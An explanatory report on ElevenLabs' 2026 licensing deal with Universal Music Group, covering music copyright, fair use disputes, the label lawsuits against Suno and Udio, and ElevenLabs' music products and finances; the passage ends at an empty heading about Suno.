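# ElevenLabs' agreement with Universal Music Group and its place among licensed AI music companies

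## What permission does an AI company need to use recorded music?

ElevenLabs is best known for software that generates lifelike speech, but it also offers a model that composes music. On 10 September 2026 it announced a multi-year licensing and product agreement with Universal Music Group (Universal), the world's biggest record company. A licence is permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid, usually for a fee. Several makers of AI music have signed licences with record companies since October 2025. Before that, the two sides dealt with each other mostly in court. What each licence allows depends on which rights it covers, and one recorded song can involve several rights held by different people.

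### Two copyrights in one song

US law treats a recorded song as two works, a musical composition and a sound recording. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings* defines a musical composition as the music together with any words, and its authors are generally the composer and the lyricist. A sound recording is one particular performance, captured in a file or on a disc, and its author is the performer, the producer or both. A 2024 court filing by Suno, a company whose software generates songs from written descriptions, gives the example of two bands recording the same songwriter's piece, which results in three copyrights, one in the song and one in each recording.

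Songwriters commonly sign over all or part of the copyright in the song (the publishing right) to a music publisher. According to Ohio State University Libraries' *What is Music Copyright?*, the publisher then looks for people who want to use the song, issues the licences, collects the money and passes on an agreed percentage. Performers commonly grant the copyright in the recording (the recording right) to their record label, so the person whose voice is on a track may well not own the recording.

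The two rights also cover different uses. An American AM or FM station that plays a record needs permission for the song but not for the recording, as the U.S. Copyright Office notes in *How Songwriters, Composers, and Performers Get Paid*. An internet service that streams or alters the same record has no such exemption and generally needs permission for both. The two rights are easily confused. Early in the litigation over AI music, several labels complained that Suno's software could produce something very like Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode", a recording that Universal owns. Suno replied that the resemblance lay largely in the melody and rhythm, which are part of the composition, and that the rights to the composition apparently belonged to two publishers outside the lawsuit.

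Universal, Sony Music and Warner Music Group (Warner), known as the major labels, hold most of the commercially important recordings. Each also has a publishing arm, according to North State Journal's *Sony, Warner, Universal sign AI music licensing deals with startup Klay*. Suno put the majors' share at well over 75% of the recordings that Americans tend to listen to. Suno had a motive to make them look dominant, but the labels describe themselves in similar terms. In UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Universal and Sony claim that, even without Warner, they hold "a great majority" of the world's most commercially valuable recordings. Independent labels do the same work for artists outside the three groups.

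Collective licensing bodies exist because nobody can negotiate with every songwriter individually. In the US, the Mechanical Licensing Collective pays songwriters and publishers when streaming services use songs under a blanket licence, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What Musicians Should Know about Copyright*. Performing rights organisations license public performances. STIM, which collects royalties in Sweden, has now devised a licence for AI training, according to *AI Music With Major-Label Support*. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) reports that GEMA, STIM's German counterpart, won a European court case against Suno.

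### How a model learns from recordings

A music generator is a neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values called weights. To train one, engineers gather recordings, often with text descriptions, remove duplicates and bad copies, and convert the rest to a common format. The weights start out random, so the network produces nothing meaningful at first. Each time the network processes an example, the software measures the error and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. This cycle repeats many times. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) cites a common comparison of these adjustments to turning knobs and dials.

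Suno trained its network on tens of millions of recordings. According to Suno, the weights hold statistical information about music, such as which sounds tend to occur in which genres, how a pop song is structured, and how drumming differs between country and hip-hop. When a user types a request, the network generates new audio that fits both the request and those patterns.

Somebody has to copy a recording before a network can process it, and the labels sued over those copies. For the law, this copying matters more than how the model works or what it retains. Suno stresses that its model does not stitch together clips from a library, which seems right as a description of the mechanism. The model could still retain parts of individual recordings, because a network that fits its training examples too closely can reproduce pieces of them. The labels say that when they wrote prompts describing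 the subject, genre and vocal style of a known track, Suno's software repeatedly returned something that closely matched it.

### Training, remixing and imitating a voice

Suppose a singer, Ines, writes a song with Tomas and records it for a label that belongs to Universal. Universal holds the recording right, and its publishing arm controls Ines's half of the song, while an independent publisher controls Tomas's half.

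An AI company first wants to train a model on the track. The file contains both works, so unless a legal exemption applies, the company needs Universal's permission for the recording and both publishers' permission for the song. A deal with Universal alone, even one that includes publishing, does not cover Tomas's half of the song. For copyright purposes, the company does not need Ines's own permission, because she has already handed over her rights. Whether anyone asks her depends on her contracts and on the terms Universal and the AI company agree on.

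Next the company wants to let listeners speed up Ines's track, turn it into a bossa nova, or join her chorus to somebody else's verse. A licence to train AI on the track does not by itself allow this. Copyright owners separately control new works based on their own, so Universal and both publishers must also agree to this use. If the listener mixes in a second track, its owners must agree too.

If the software performs the song afresh and uses none of the original sounds, the recording right does not cover the result. Under section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act, the owner of a recording has no claim against an independent recording of other sounds, however closely it imitates the first. This rule allowed Taylor Swift to re-record her old albums when someone else owned the originals. Suno says the record industry itself wanted the limit in 1971, when Congress first gave recordings federal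 protection, because labels feared lawsuits over records that merely shared a style. The AI company would still need permission to use the song, because the tune and words are Ines's and Tomas's.

Finally, a user asks for a brand-new song in Ines's voice. The song uses nothing from "The Last Tram to Elsmere", so the publishers have no claim, and under section 114(b) the recording right doesn't cover an imitation of her voice. The company now needs to consider Ines's own consent. Her main legal protection in the US is the right of publicity, which covers the commercial use of a person's identity under laws that vary by state. A contract can give her firmer control. On the platform planned by Universal and the AI music company Udio, for example, artists decide whether users may mimic their voices. Building a good imitation may also involve copying Ines's recordings, and the company would then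 need permission to train on them.

### Fair use

The exemption that might spare a company the training licence is fair use, a US defence under which some copying needs no permission. A company that relies on it carries the burden of proof. The statute lists four factors, which judges weigh together and not by formula:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
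- how much of the work the copier took, and how important that part was
- the effect on the work's market or value

AI companies rely most on the purpose of their copying. Judges look at whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose or character and does not simply replace the original. Suno argues that nobody hears its training copies and that they are used only to extract patterns. It also says that nobody owns a genre or a style, and that its finished songs infringe nothing. It cites several precedents, including the case over Google's scanning of entire libraries to build a search index of books. A case about Sega helps Suno more, because the court excused a company that had copied Sega's software to sell games in direct competition with Sega's own.

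AI companies also argue that licensing is impractical. Meta, for example, told the Copyright Office that training takes more material than anyone could reasonably license piece by piece. This argument seems weaker for music than for text, because three companies control much of the valuable catalogue and the startup Klay says it has trained a music model entirely on licensed recordings.

The labels argue that all four fair use factors weigh against Suno. They say that its purpose is commercial and its songs serve the same purpose as records, that recordings are the kind of creative work copyright protects most strongly, that Suno took the recordings' key expressive features, and that the resulting songs damage both sales and licensing. As evidence of that damage, they cite Suno's more than 12 million users and individual Suno songs with more than 5 million streams.

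The Copyright Office agrees with the record labels more on music than on AI in general. It thinks that training a general-purpose model on large and varied data will often be transformative. But when a company trains a model on recordings to make more recordings, the output competes for the same listeners, and the Office calls uses of that kind "at best, modestly transformative". It also rejects the comparison with a human musician who learns by listening, because a student isn't allowed to copy a whole library in order to learn. The Office's views are advisory, and judges can disagree with them.

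A few federal courts have accepted fair use for AI training and others have rejected it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno urges court to throw out record labels' 'stream-ripping' allegations*. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had used a rival's summaries of court opinions to build a competing legal search tool. The labels' and publishers' trade bodies had filed a brief in the case, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (2026). The ruling is a setback for AI companies, but it concerned legal research and does not bind the Massachusetts court hearing Suno's case. That court had not decided the fair use question at the end of October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). It therefore remains unsettled whether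 an AI company in the US needs a licence to train on music, and a company that buys one is partly paying to avoid that uncertainty.

### The lawsuits of June 2024

On 24 June 2024, labels from all three major groups sued Suno in Massachusetts and Uncharted Labs, the company behind Udio, in New York. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the labels' trade body, managed both suits. The labels alleged that the two companies had copied decades' worth of the world's most popular recordings without permission and been evasive about it, and could now flood the market with machine-made substitutes. According to Insurance Journal's *Music Labels Sue AI Companies Suno, Udio for Copyright Infringement* (2024), the evidence included users' recreations of elements of The Temptations' "My Girl" and Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You", and generated vocals that the labels called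 indistinguishable from Michael Jackson's.

The labels sought declarations of infringement, orders to stop, and damages, according to RIAA's *Record Companies Bring Landmark Cases for Responsible AI Against Suno and Udio* (2024). They asked for up to $150,000 per song and named 662 songs against Suno and 1,670 against Udio, for maximums of about $99 million and $250 million. The labels described their list against Suno as a sample, so its potential liability was larger than $99 million. Suno had just raised $125 million.

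No publishers joined as plaintiffs, although their trade body praised the lawsuits. The labels offered Suno's soundalike songs only as evidence of what had gone into the training data. They did not claim that the songs themselves infringed their recordings, which would have been hard to win under section 114(b), and Suno called this a fatal concession. Udio argued at the time that training captures musical ideas "owned by no one", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Major record labels sue AI companies for allegedly stealing copyrighted music* (2024). Universal and Warner have since settled with Udio, and Warner with Suno, while Universal and Sony are still suing Suno.

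### Opt-in and closed platforms

The licences that followed often include an opt-in rule, which lets a company use an artist's work or voice only if the artist agrees. This gives someone like Ines a veto even though she has no copyright left to withhold. But the veto depends on the contract's wording, which could offer her a choice about remixes and voice imitation without mentioning training. The contract also might not settle what happens if she agrees and Tomas refuses. The law firm Manatt warns in *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* that several contributors to one recording may disagree about what an AI platform can do with it.

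A closed platform is a service whose output people can play and share inside it but cannot download or release elsewhere. Udio, which describes itself as a "closed system", is the standard example. Labels like this arrangement because a remix that can't leave the platform can't compete with the original for plays on Spotify. Udio's subscribers complained so much about losing downloads that the company briefly restored them for existing songs. How much a download ban hurts an AI company depends on what it sells. A service where fans play around with favourite songs can probably accept one. Suno lets paying subscribers put their songs on streaming services, so a ban would remove much of what they pay for.

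## What did Universal and ElevenLabs agree, and what did they leave unsaid?

The contract between Universal and ElevenLabs is private, so almost everything outsiders know comes from a short joint announcement that Universal Music Group (2026) published on 10 September. ElevenLabs posted nearly the same text on its site. The agreement is ElevenLabs' first with a major label. ElevenLabs will launch a music platform for fans, and the two companies will jointly develop AI audio products for artists and songwriters. They also plan further products in "the months and years to come".

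### The licence and the tools for artists

The companies give no end date for the multi-year licence and don't specify which rights it covers. When Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, it made clear that it was licensing both recordings and publishing, according to Manatt. This time the companies refer only to "licensed music". But the licence probably covers both, because they mention songwriters throughout and most of what they have planned for fans would be unlawful without rights in the songs.

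The tools for artists and songwriters are even less clear, because the companies name no product and give no timetable. A tool that cleans up a vocal take might need nothing from Universal's catalogue, while a model that learns from Universal's recordings would need a training licence. When Universal agreed to similar joint work with Stability AI, a company best known for image generation, in October 2025, the partners did promise "responsibly trained" AI.

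Universal and ElevenLabs call their collaboration the first of its kind, perhaps because it combines licensing with product development. Universal had licensed the AI music company Udio more than ten months earlier, although The Next Web's *ElevenLabs signs its first major-label deal* describes ElevenLabs as the first AI audio company that Universal has licensed.

### What fans could do on the platform

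The companies say fans will be able to use music by "participating artists and songwriters" to make remixes, mashups and new interpretations of tracks, and to have "personalized vocal experiences". These uses need different combinations of permission to train, permission to remix and consent to imitate a voice.

A remix, such as one that puts a new beat under the singer, needs a remix licence but not necessarily a training licence. When a fan selects Ines's track, software can take it as input, separate her voice from the instruments and build a new backing, even if the model was never trained on that track.

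A mashup combines parts of two or more tracks, and the owners of every track must agree. Fans will probably be limited to combining tracks by participating Universal artists unless other companies also license their music to the platform.

"New track interpretations" could mean at least two things. If the software keeps Ines's singing and changes the arrangement, the result is much like a remix and needs the same permissions. If the software makes an entirely new recording of her song in another style, the result is closer to a cover version, and ElevenLabs would mainly need permission from the publishers. The difference affects who earns money, because a cover generates income for the songwriters but the performer on the original record has no automatic claim to it.

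The last function is the vaguest and probably the most sensitive. A fan might sing one of Ines's songs and have the software polish the result. That requires rights in the song, and in the recording if the fan sings over the original backing track, but it doesn't involve imitating Ines. Or the software might imitate Ines's voice to sing the fan's name or record a birthday greeting. ElevenLabs would then need Ines's own consent.

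ElevenLabs' speech software can copy real people's voices, which The Next Web notes is what the music industry fought hardest to control. In 2023, Universal got streaming services to remove an AI-generated fake of two of its artists. In the EU, a service that generates the voices of identifiable people must meet the AI Act's transparency rules even if it has licensed the music.

ElevenLabs' record on consent is mixed. According to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs’s $11B valuation is more than twice the size of Suno’s*, the actor Michael Caine and more than 25 other figures have put their voices on a marketplace where companies must request approval to use them. But two voice actors sued ElevenLabs, alleging that it cloned their voices to create default options on its platform, and it settled in November 2025. When Universal signed, ElevenLabs also faced a class action, filed in May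 2026 by a group of journalists and voice workers who alleged that it extracted voiceprints from recordings without their consent.

### No launch by December 2026

Universal and ElevenLabs described the platform as "now in development". But the headline of Angelo's (2026) article for the news site Semafor, *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, reads as if the service had already opened. Music Week's *UMG and ElevenLabs to launch AI-powered music platform* correctly put the launch in the future. Engadget's *Universal Music Group is collaborating with ElevenLabs* reported that the software had no apparent name and no release date.

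As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have announced a name, price or launch date for the platform, and there is still no sign that fans can use it. Spotify's planned tool for AI covers and remixes is further along, at least in public. Spotify aims to launch it in the first quarter of 2027 and is considering a price of $4 to $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026).

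### Separate products, possibly the same models

ElevenLabs will offer the platform separately from its two existing music products. Music API lets businesses and developers use ElevenLabs' music models in their own software, and ElevenMusic is the company's app for making songs.

The companies give no reason for the separation, but two are easy to guess. Business customers want music they can use freely in films, games and advertisements, while Universal is likely to want limits on what people do with an altered version of a famous record. A separate service lets ElevenLabs impose those limits without restricting its API customers. It also makes it simpler to count uses of Universal's music without including other artists' tracks.

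The only licensed product the companies have described is for fans, and they say it is distinct from the API that developers use. So The Next Web seems wrong, or at least premature, to argue that the agreement lets ElevenLabs offer developers something its rivals cannot.

The same model can power several products, so the promise that the platform will be "distinct and offered separately" tells us how customers will get it but not what ElevenLabs may do with Universal's recordings. ElevenLabs could have permission to train a model on those recordings and use it in everything it sells, or only in the fan platform. It could also have no training licence and build the platform on models it already has.

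A remark by Mati Staniszewski, ElevenLabs' cofounder and chief executive, fits the last possibility slightly better. He said that ElevenLabs would combine its "AI models and products" with Universal's "global community and rights management expertise", and didn't mention Universal's recordings as training material. But executives write such statements for publicity, so this one is weak evidence of the contract's terms.

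The word "training" is also missing from the rest of the announcement. By contrast, in October 2025 Lucian Grainge, Universal's chairman and chief executive, told investors that Udio's new platform "will be ethically trained on authorized and licensed music", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *3 things you might have missed from Universal’s Q3 earnings call*. Universal may have left training out this time because ElevenLabs has no training licence, but it also had a special reason to reassure people about Udio, which it had spent sixteen months suing over training data. As things stand, neither businesses that use the API nor Universal's artists can assume that Universal has approved the model behind it, or that ElevenLabs will keep the artists' recordings out of that model.

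### The licensing talks of 2025

Training had at least come up in talks between the majors and AI companies. On 2 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Universal and Warner could each sign AI licences within weeks. The talks involved ElevenLabs, Stability AI, Suno, Udio and Klay, according to KSL's *Universal Music, Warner Music nearing AI licensing deals, Financial Times reports*. Music Week's *Universal and Warner close to 'landmark' AI licensing deals* notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and that neither label commented. The other press accounts repeat this report and don't independently confirm it.

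Music Business Worldwide's *Record labels could strike 'landmark' AI music licensing deals 'within weeks'* gives the fullest summary of the talks. Negotiators discussed licences for both generating tracks and training models, and hoped to include settlements for past use of the labels' music. The labels wanted a small payment each time an AI company used their music, much as streaming services pay per play. They also wanted the AI companies to develop technology to detect their music in AI output, similar to YouTube's Content ID system for finding copyrighted material in videos.

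A remix service makes this kind of payment easier because the platform can log each use of Ines's track when a fan selects it. If a model trained on millions of tracks generates a new song instead, it is much harder to work out which tracks contributed and by how much. This may be one reason Universal and ElevenLabs are starting with remixes, though neither has said so.

Speaking about training on "the entire history of music", an unnamed senior label executive told the Financial Times that it would be impossible to go back to artists about each use of their music, and that most artists trust their label to make the right deals for them. The labels may treat remixes of a named artist's track differently.

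Universal announced its licence with Udio within four weeks of the newspaper's report, but its agreement with ElevenLabs took more than eleven months. No one has publicly explained the delay, and the final contract may be quite different from what the two sides were discussing in 2025.

### What the companies have not disclosed

Universal and ElevenLabs haven't named any participating artists or said how many they expect. The platform might open with a few dozen tracks or a large part of Universal's catalogue, so outsiders can't yet judge how much it will appeal to fans.

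The companies also never use the term "opt in". The Next Web and Engadget both take "participating" to mean that artists will choose whether to join. That is the natural reading, since Universal has promised artists an opt-in for Udio's new platform. But an artist can also "participate" because a label with the right to license the recordings has included them. Even if artists do choose, agreeing to remixes may or may not also mean agreeing to voice imitation or training.

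The companies disclose no payments. ElevenLabs might have agreed to pay an advance, which it would deduct from later royalties. Universal would then earn something even if fans ignored the platform. If ElevenLabs pays only a share of revenue, Universal and its artists carry more of the risk. Without knowing the payment structure or amounts, outsiders can't estimate what the agreement is worth or compare its price with other AI licences. They also can't tell whether any of the money is for past use of Universal's music.

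Universal's terms could affect other rights holders. The music publisher Kobalt signed a licence with ElevenLabs in 2025. If an owner of recordings later negotiates better terms, ElevenLabs must automatically give Kobalt the same, according to Music Business Worldwide. Whether this clause applies to a separate platform isn't public, so it is unclear if a generous deal for Universal would also increase what ElevenLabs owes Kobalt.

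Universal might have received equity as well. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the majors wanted small stakes in Suno and Udio on top of licence fees, and Universal has since invested in Stability AI. The announcement doesn't mention a stake in ElevenLabs, which investors valued at $11 billion in February 2026, but the omission isn't strong evidence that Universal has none. If it has one, part of its return depends on the value of ElevenLabs as a whole, and it may be hard to say how much of that return any particular artist has earned.

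On artists' shares, Grainge spoke of "new revenue opportunities for the creative community", and Staniszewski said the companies would ensure that artists and songwriters are "fairly compensated". Neither gave a percentage or a formula. Manatt, discussing Universal's earlier AI deals, suggests that artists ask when the money will reach their accounts, how they can audit it, and whether they will learn how often a platform uses their work. It also suggests asking whether the label will put AI income toward an artist's unrecouped balance, meaning the advances and costs the label has yet to earn back. If it does, an artist whose music is popular on the platform might still receive no cash.

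ElevenLabs is not Universal's only AI partner, and Grainge described it as joining a "growing ecosystem of partners". ElevenLabs could still have exclusive rights to something narrower, such as personalised vocals. Universal could also have barred ElevenLabs from adding other majors' music to the same platform. Until the companies disclose these terms, it is unclear whether fans will ever be able to combine a Universal track with one from Sony or Warner.

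The companies also haven't said whether fans can download what they make. Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, said that keeping Udio's platform closed would avoid "direct cannibalization" of artists' own tracks, according to Hollywood Entertainment News' *Why the Biggest Record Company Is Teaming Up With the AI-Music Company*. Universal presumably wants the same from ElevenLabs, but it hasn't said so, and the remixes might yet end up on Spotify beside the originals. The Next Web also asks who will own a vocal that a fan generates and how anyone could license it to others. For now, fans who want to release a remix or earn money from it have no terms to rely on.

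## What music business did ElevenLabs have, and what does the agreement add?

ElevenLabs worked on speech before music. Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dąbkowski founded the company in 2022, and its first product read text aloud in a lifelike voice. Customers now use its voices in audiobooks, games and voice agents, which are programs that talk with a company's customers. In December 2024 ElevenLabs announced a partnership with Bertelsmann, the parent of the music company BMG. The partnership included plans for AI-generated music features, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals*.

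Two ElevenLabs music products have nearly identical names. Eleven Music (two words) is a music-generating model first released in August 2025, and ElevenMusic (one word) is a consumer app launched in April 2026. Press reports often use one name for both, and some date the app to 2025, when only the model existed.

### The first model, and licences for a later one

On 5 August 2025, ElevenLabs released Eleven Music, a model that generates a track within minutes from a user's description in words, with or without vocals. The same day, it announced licences with Merlin and Kobalt. Merlin negotiates digital licences for independent labels and distributors, which together have about 15% of the recorded music market. Kobalt, the largest independent music publisher, says it represents on average more than 35% of the top 100 songs and albums in the US and UK.

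The two licences were for a later model, Eleven Music Pro, which ElevenLabs expected to release within months. It built its first music model with other partners. The trade magazine Billboard mentions earlier deals with Landr, a music production and distribution service, and SourceAudio, which licenses music for use in video. The SourceAudio deal gave ElevenLabs access to millions of songs already cleared for AI training.

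ElevenLabs has since released models under version numbers, and it doesn't seem to have said whether any of them is the promised Pro model. It describes its current music products as licensed, which may well be true, but outsiders can't tell how much Merlin and Kobalt music went into the models customers use today.

ElevenLabs initially targeted business customers. Kobalt told its songwriters in an email that the model would supply studios and brands with custom audio, such as background music, novelty songs and tracks that people could safely use in social media posts. Kobalt also said that the model's output would contain no lyrics, song titles or names from the licensed catalogue and no identifiable soundalikes, and that watermarks and audio fingerprints would help monitor its use.

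ElevenLabs also banned users from putting the name of any artist, songwriter, song, album, label or publisher in a prompt. The ban remains in ElevenLabs' *Music Terms* (2026), last updated on 9 October. In the same document, the company tells customers that it doesn't guarantee any track carries a watermark. That doesn't necessarily break its promise to Kobalt, but it makes the safeguard look weaker than the email implied.

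### Who could opt in, and how the pool pays

Artists and songwriters represented by Merlin's members and Kobalt could choose whether ElevenLabs trained on their work. Billboard reports that, at least initially, only those whose recordings and songs were entirely controlled by Merlin members and Kobalt were eligible. This avoids the problem of split ownership by excluding tracks partly controlled by anyone else.

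Suppose Kobalt is the independent publisher that controls Tomas's half of "The Last Tram to Elsmere", and Tomas wants to take part. The track still doesn't qualify, because Universal controls the recording and Ines's half of the song. If Ines had recorded it for a Merlin label, her half of the song would still have kept it out. Many hits have several writers with different publishers and a major label behind the recording, so Kobalt's share of the charts is probably a poor guide to how many hits ElevenLabs could use.

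Participants who joined through Kobalt were to share a royalty pool. Each participant's share depends on how many of their works ElevenLabs used for training, relative to everyone else's. A source close to the deal told Billboard that the shares are then weighted by the songs' popularity on other digital services. Merlin's terms are less well known, but a source described a similar payment structure.

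The actual weights are secret, so this example is invented. Three songwriters share a pool of $8,000. Each earns points equal to their number of songs multiplied by a popularity weight, and receives a share of the pool proportional to those points.

| Songwriter | Songs used | Popularity weight | Points | Payment by song count alone | Payment with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | 10 | 10 | 100 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
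| Marek | 30 | 2 | 60 | $3,000 | $2,400 |
| Odile | 40 | 1 | 40 | $4,000 | $1,600 |

Odile supplied half the songs and gets a fifth of the money. She could fairly object that a model may learn as much about harmony or drumming from an obscure song as from a hit. But Leila might never have opted in for the same rate per song as everyone else, and a company that wants well-known music has to attract people like her.

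If a fourth songwriter joins with 200 points and the pool stays at $8,000, the first three each lose half their income, and Leila's payment falls to $2,000. Their income therefore depends heavily on how ElevenLabs sets the size of the pool, which isn't public. A songwriter's share also doesn't depend on what the model produces. If customers generate thousands of tracks that sound a bit like Odile's, her share stays the same, and she earns more only if the pool grows.

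Kobalt's licence is worldwide and lasts two years, so it will run out in about August 2027 if the term began around the announcement. A clause entitles Kobalt to terms as good as any label's, which matters because publishers have historically earned less than labels when both license the same track. David Israelite, head of the US music publishers' trade body, had argued a few months earlier that the song is at least as valuable as the recording in an AI model.

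### From background music to a fan app

ElevenLabs put the ElevenMusic app on Apple's App Store on 1 April 2026 and launched the full service on 29 April. Users can stream tracks by about 4,000 mostly emerging artists, change a track's genre or tempo, or start a new song from a lyric, a melody or a mood. Billboard saw this as a significant shift from serving professional clients who need background music to serving everyday fans.

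ElevenLabs' best-known artists appeared on two albums it assembled itself. The first, released in January 2026, featured Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel. The second had eight tracks for users to remix, made by songwriters and producers who had mostly worked on other people's records, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform*.

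On 30 April, Believe, which distributes music by independent artists, confirmed that it had licensed ElevenLabs too, and announced that it and its distribution service TuneCore would block AI-generated tracks from unlicensed platforms. A licence can therefore benefit an AI company beyond giving it the right to use a catalogue. Presumably, ElevenLabs customers can still release songs through TuneCore, while customers of unlicensed rivals have to find another distributor.

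How ElevenMusic pays artists is less clear than how the Kobalt pool works. ElevenLabs said it had paid more than $11 million to people who share their voices through its voice library, and that it would extend a similar model to music. PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Opened a Music Store While Taylor Swift Lawyered Up* reported that royalties depend on listener engagement and platform revenue, but that the company hadn't disclosed the payout structure. ElevenLabs' *Do I need to pay to use ElevenMusic?* lists earning royalties as a benefit of the paid plan, so free users apparently earn nothing when others play their songs.

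The newest model, Music v2.5, became the app's default on 11 September 2026, the day after the Universal announcement. In *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet*, Mulliner (2026) wrote for ElevenLabs that the agreement "is separate from Music v2.5". The model was therefore probably not trained on Universal's recordings under the new licence, but the statement doesn't rule out their use in a later model.

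### What users can download, sell and release

ElevenMusic has a free plan and a Pro plan at $9.99 a month. Free users can download five lossless tracks a day, and Pro users can download 400 a month. Before September, Pro users got only ten high-quality downloads a month. Users can post tracks inside the app, save them directly to SoundCloud or take the files elsewhere (White, 2026, *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative*).

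Mulliner says users have rights in what they make on either plan and keep those rights if they cancel. But according to a note in smaller type, rights and commercial use vary by plan, so a free user who has rights in a song can't assume they're allowed to sell it.

ElevenMusic users can download original songs, but ElevenLabs blocks downloads of tracks that reference other artists' songs, which presumably includes remixes of the 4,000 artists' music. If Universal wants to keep remixes on the planned fan platform, ElevenLabs already has a system that would do this.

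Businesses and video makers get music through ElevenCreative, the company's general production tool, or through the API. White says that ElevenCreative and the ElevenMusic app use the same underlying technology, but ElevenLabs sells them separately and under different rules. These are the limits for ElevenCreative and the API as of October 2026:

| Plan | Music generated per month | Downloads per month | Release on streaming services |
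|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 11 minutes | None | No |
| Starter | 17 minutes | 30 minutes | No |
| Creator | 62 minutes | 250 minutes | Yes |
| Pro | 304 minutes | 500 minutes | Yes |
| Scale | 1,100 minutes | 1,500 minutes | Yes |
| Business | 4,800 minutes | 4,000 minutes | Yes |
| Both enterprise plans | Custom | Custom | Yes |

Every plan, including the free one, allows commercial use, but only the top enterprise plan covers film, television, radio and larger video games. A small studio can put the music in a game that has earned less than $500,000 if the studio's games revenue was under $1 million in its last financial year. Free users must credit Eleven Music and can't download their tracks.

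Customers generally can't resell access to the model or build a library of tracks for others to license. A library like that would compete with ElevenLabs and possibly with partners such as SourceAudio.

ElevenLabs has been giving customers more freedom with original songs. Under earlier terms from ElevenLabs (2025), free users couldn't use their tracks commercially, and in August 2025 even enterprise customers couldn't release tracks on streaming services. The looser rules are one more reason to keep Universal's music in a separate product.

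### A company that mostly sells voices

Investors valued ElevenLabs at $11 billion in February 2026, when it raised $500 million. In September, employees sold $300 million of shares at a $22 billion valuation (ElevenLabs, 2026). Bloomberg reported on 25 November that the company was in early talks to raise money at a $33 billion valuation, with a round planned for the first quarter of 2027 (as cited in Stanciuc, 2026).

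Annual recurring revenue, which projects current subscriptions and contracts over a full year, has grown almost as fast:

- $350 million at the end of 2025
- more than $500 million by May 2026
- $600 million in September 2026
- $700 million in November 2026, according to one person who spoke to Bloomberg

Forbes estimated that ElevenLabs made a profit of $116 million in 2025. In September, Dina (2026) reported in *‘Let our people share in some of the value’* that the company may go public within two and a half years.

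ElevenLabs doesn't appear to have published a revenue figure for music alone. It gets 55% of its revenue from enterprise customers and credits much of its growth to voice agents, which now handle more than 15 million conversations a week. Music is therefore probably a small part of the business, though its share is hard to estimate. We can't infer much from the September valuation or the November talks about what investors think the Universal agreement is worth.

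The size of the rest of the business still matters to a record label. A company with $700 million in recurring revenue can pay an advance and keep a music service going for a while even if few fans subscribe, both of which would be harder for a startup that sells only music.

### Lawsuits over voices, none over music

No label or publisher appears to have sued ElevenLabs over music as of early December 2026. The two lawsuits Music Business Worldwide described in its September report on the Universal agreement concern people's voices.

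Voice actors Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett filed the cloning suit in federal court in Delaware, and it ended in the November 2025 settlement. The class action over voiceprints, which are measurements that can identify a speaker, began in federal court in Illinois on 11 May 2026 and was still going in September. Illinois law requires a company to get written consent before it collects a voiceprint.

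ElevenLabs has avoided lawsuits over music partly because of timing. The major labels sued Suno and Udio more than a year before ElevenLabs released a music model, so by then any newcomer could see the legal risk of unlicensed training. ElevenLabs says it trained on cleared material from the start, and its early deals with SourceAudio, Merlin and Kobalt make that plausible. Still, the lack of lawsuits doesn't prove that every recording in the training data was licensed.

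The voice cases matter more for the planned fan platform than for a service that only makes background music. Any voice imitation on the platform would need the artist's consent, and people who use their voices professionally have already sued ElevenLabs twice for allegedly imitating them without consent.

### What Universal adds

The agreement's most obvious addition is famous music. ElevenLabs already had software that remixes existing tracks, an app to offer it in and thousands of artists whose music people could remix, but it lacked songs that most people already love. A remix service depends on familiar music far more than a generator of background music does, because someone who has never heard a track has little reason to want a bossa nova version of it.

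The independent licences couldn't easily fill this gap. Merlin and Kobalt licensed their catalogues for training, and the rule on full control excluded songs with divided ownership. Universal has a huge stock of recordings and a large publishing arm, so for some hits it can grant all the rights a remix needs. For a song like Ines's, with a co-writer at another publisher, ElevenLabs still needs someone else's permission. Its relationship with Kobalt might help, but the 2025 licence was for training a model whose output would contain no recognisable songs. A fan platform would probably need a new or amended agreement.

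Universal can also help ElevenLabs find willing artists. ElevenLabs has recruited individual celebrities for its voice marketplace and a few singers for its albums, which is slow work. Universal already has contracts and working relationships with its artists, and can approach many of them at once with an offer their label supports. How much this helps depends on how many accept. A platform with 50 stars might draw more fans than ElevenMusic does with 4,000 emerging artists, but neither company has named any participants.

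The agreement's effect on ElevenLabs' standing with other labels is harder to judge. Universal has sued AI music companies, so its decision to sign with this one should reassure cautious rights holders, though independent companies had already trusted ElevenLabs for more than a year by then. In August 2025 Staniszewski said he would "love to work with" all three major labels. As of early December 2026, neither Sony nor Warner appears to have signed, and no other large music licence seems to have followed Universal's.

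Without Sony and Warner, fans of many of the world's most popular artists won't find those artists' songs to remix. Mashups are affected most, because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the catalogue's size. If Universal supplied half of the hits fans wanted, only about a quarter of the pairs they might think of would be two Universal tracks. Songs that Universal recorded could also be missing if their writers are with Sony's or Warner's publishing arms.

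Kobalt's equal-terms clause could make those gaps more expensive to close. If the clause applies to the fan platform, any better rate that Sony or Warner negotiates would also raise what ElevenLabs owes Kobalt. ElevenLabs can probably afford that, but whether it wants to pay may depend on how many fans Universal's music attracts first.

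## How does Suno's route to licences differ?

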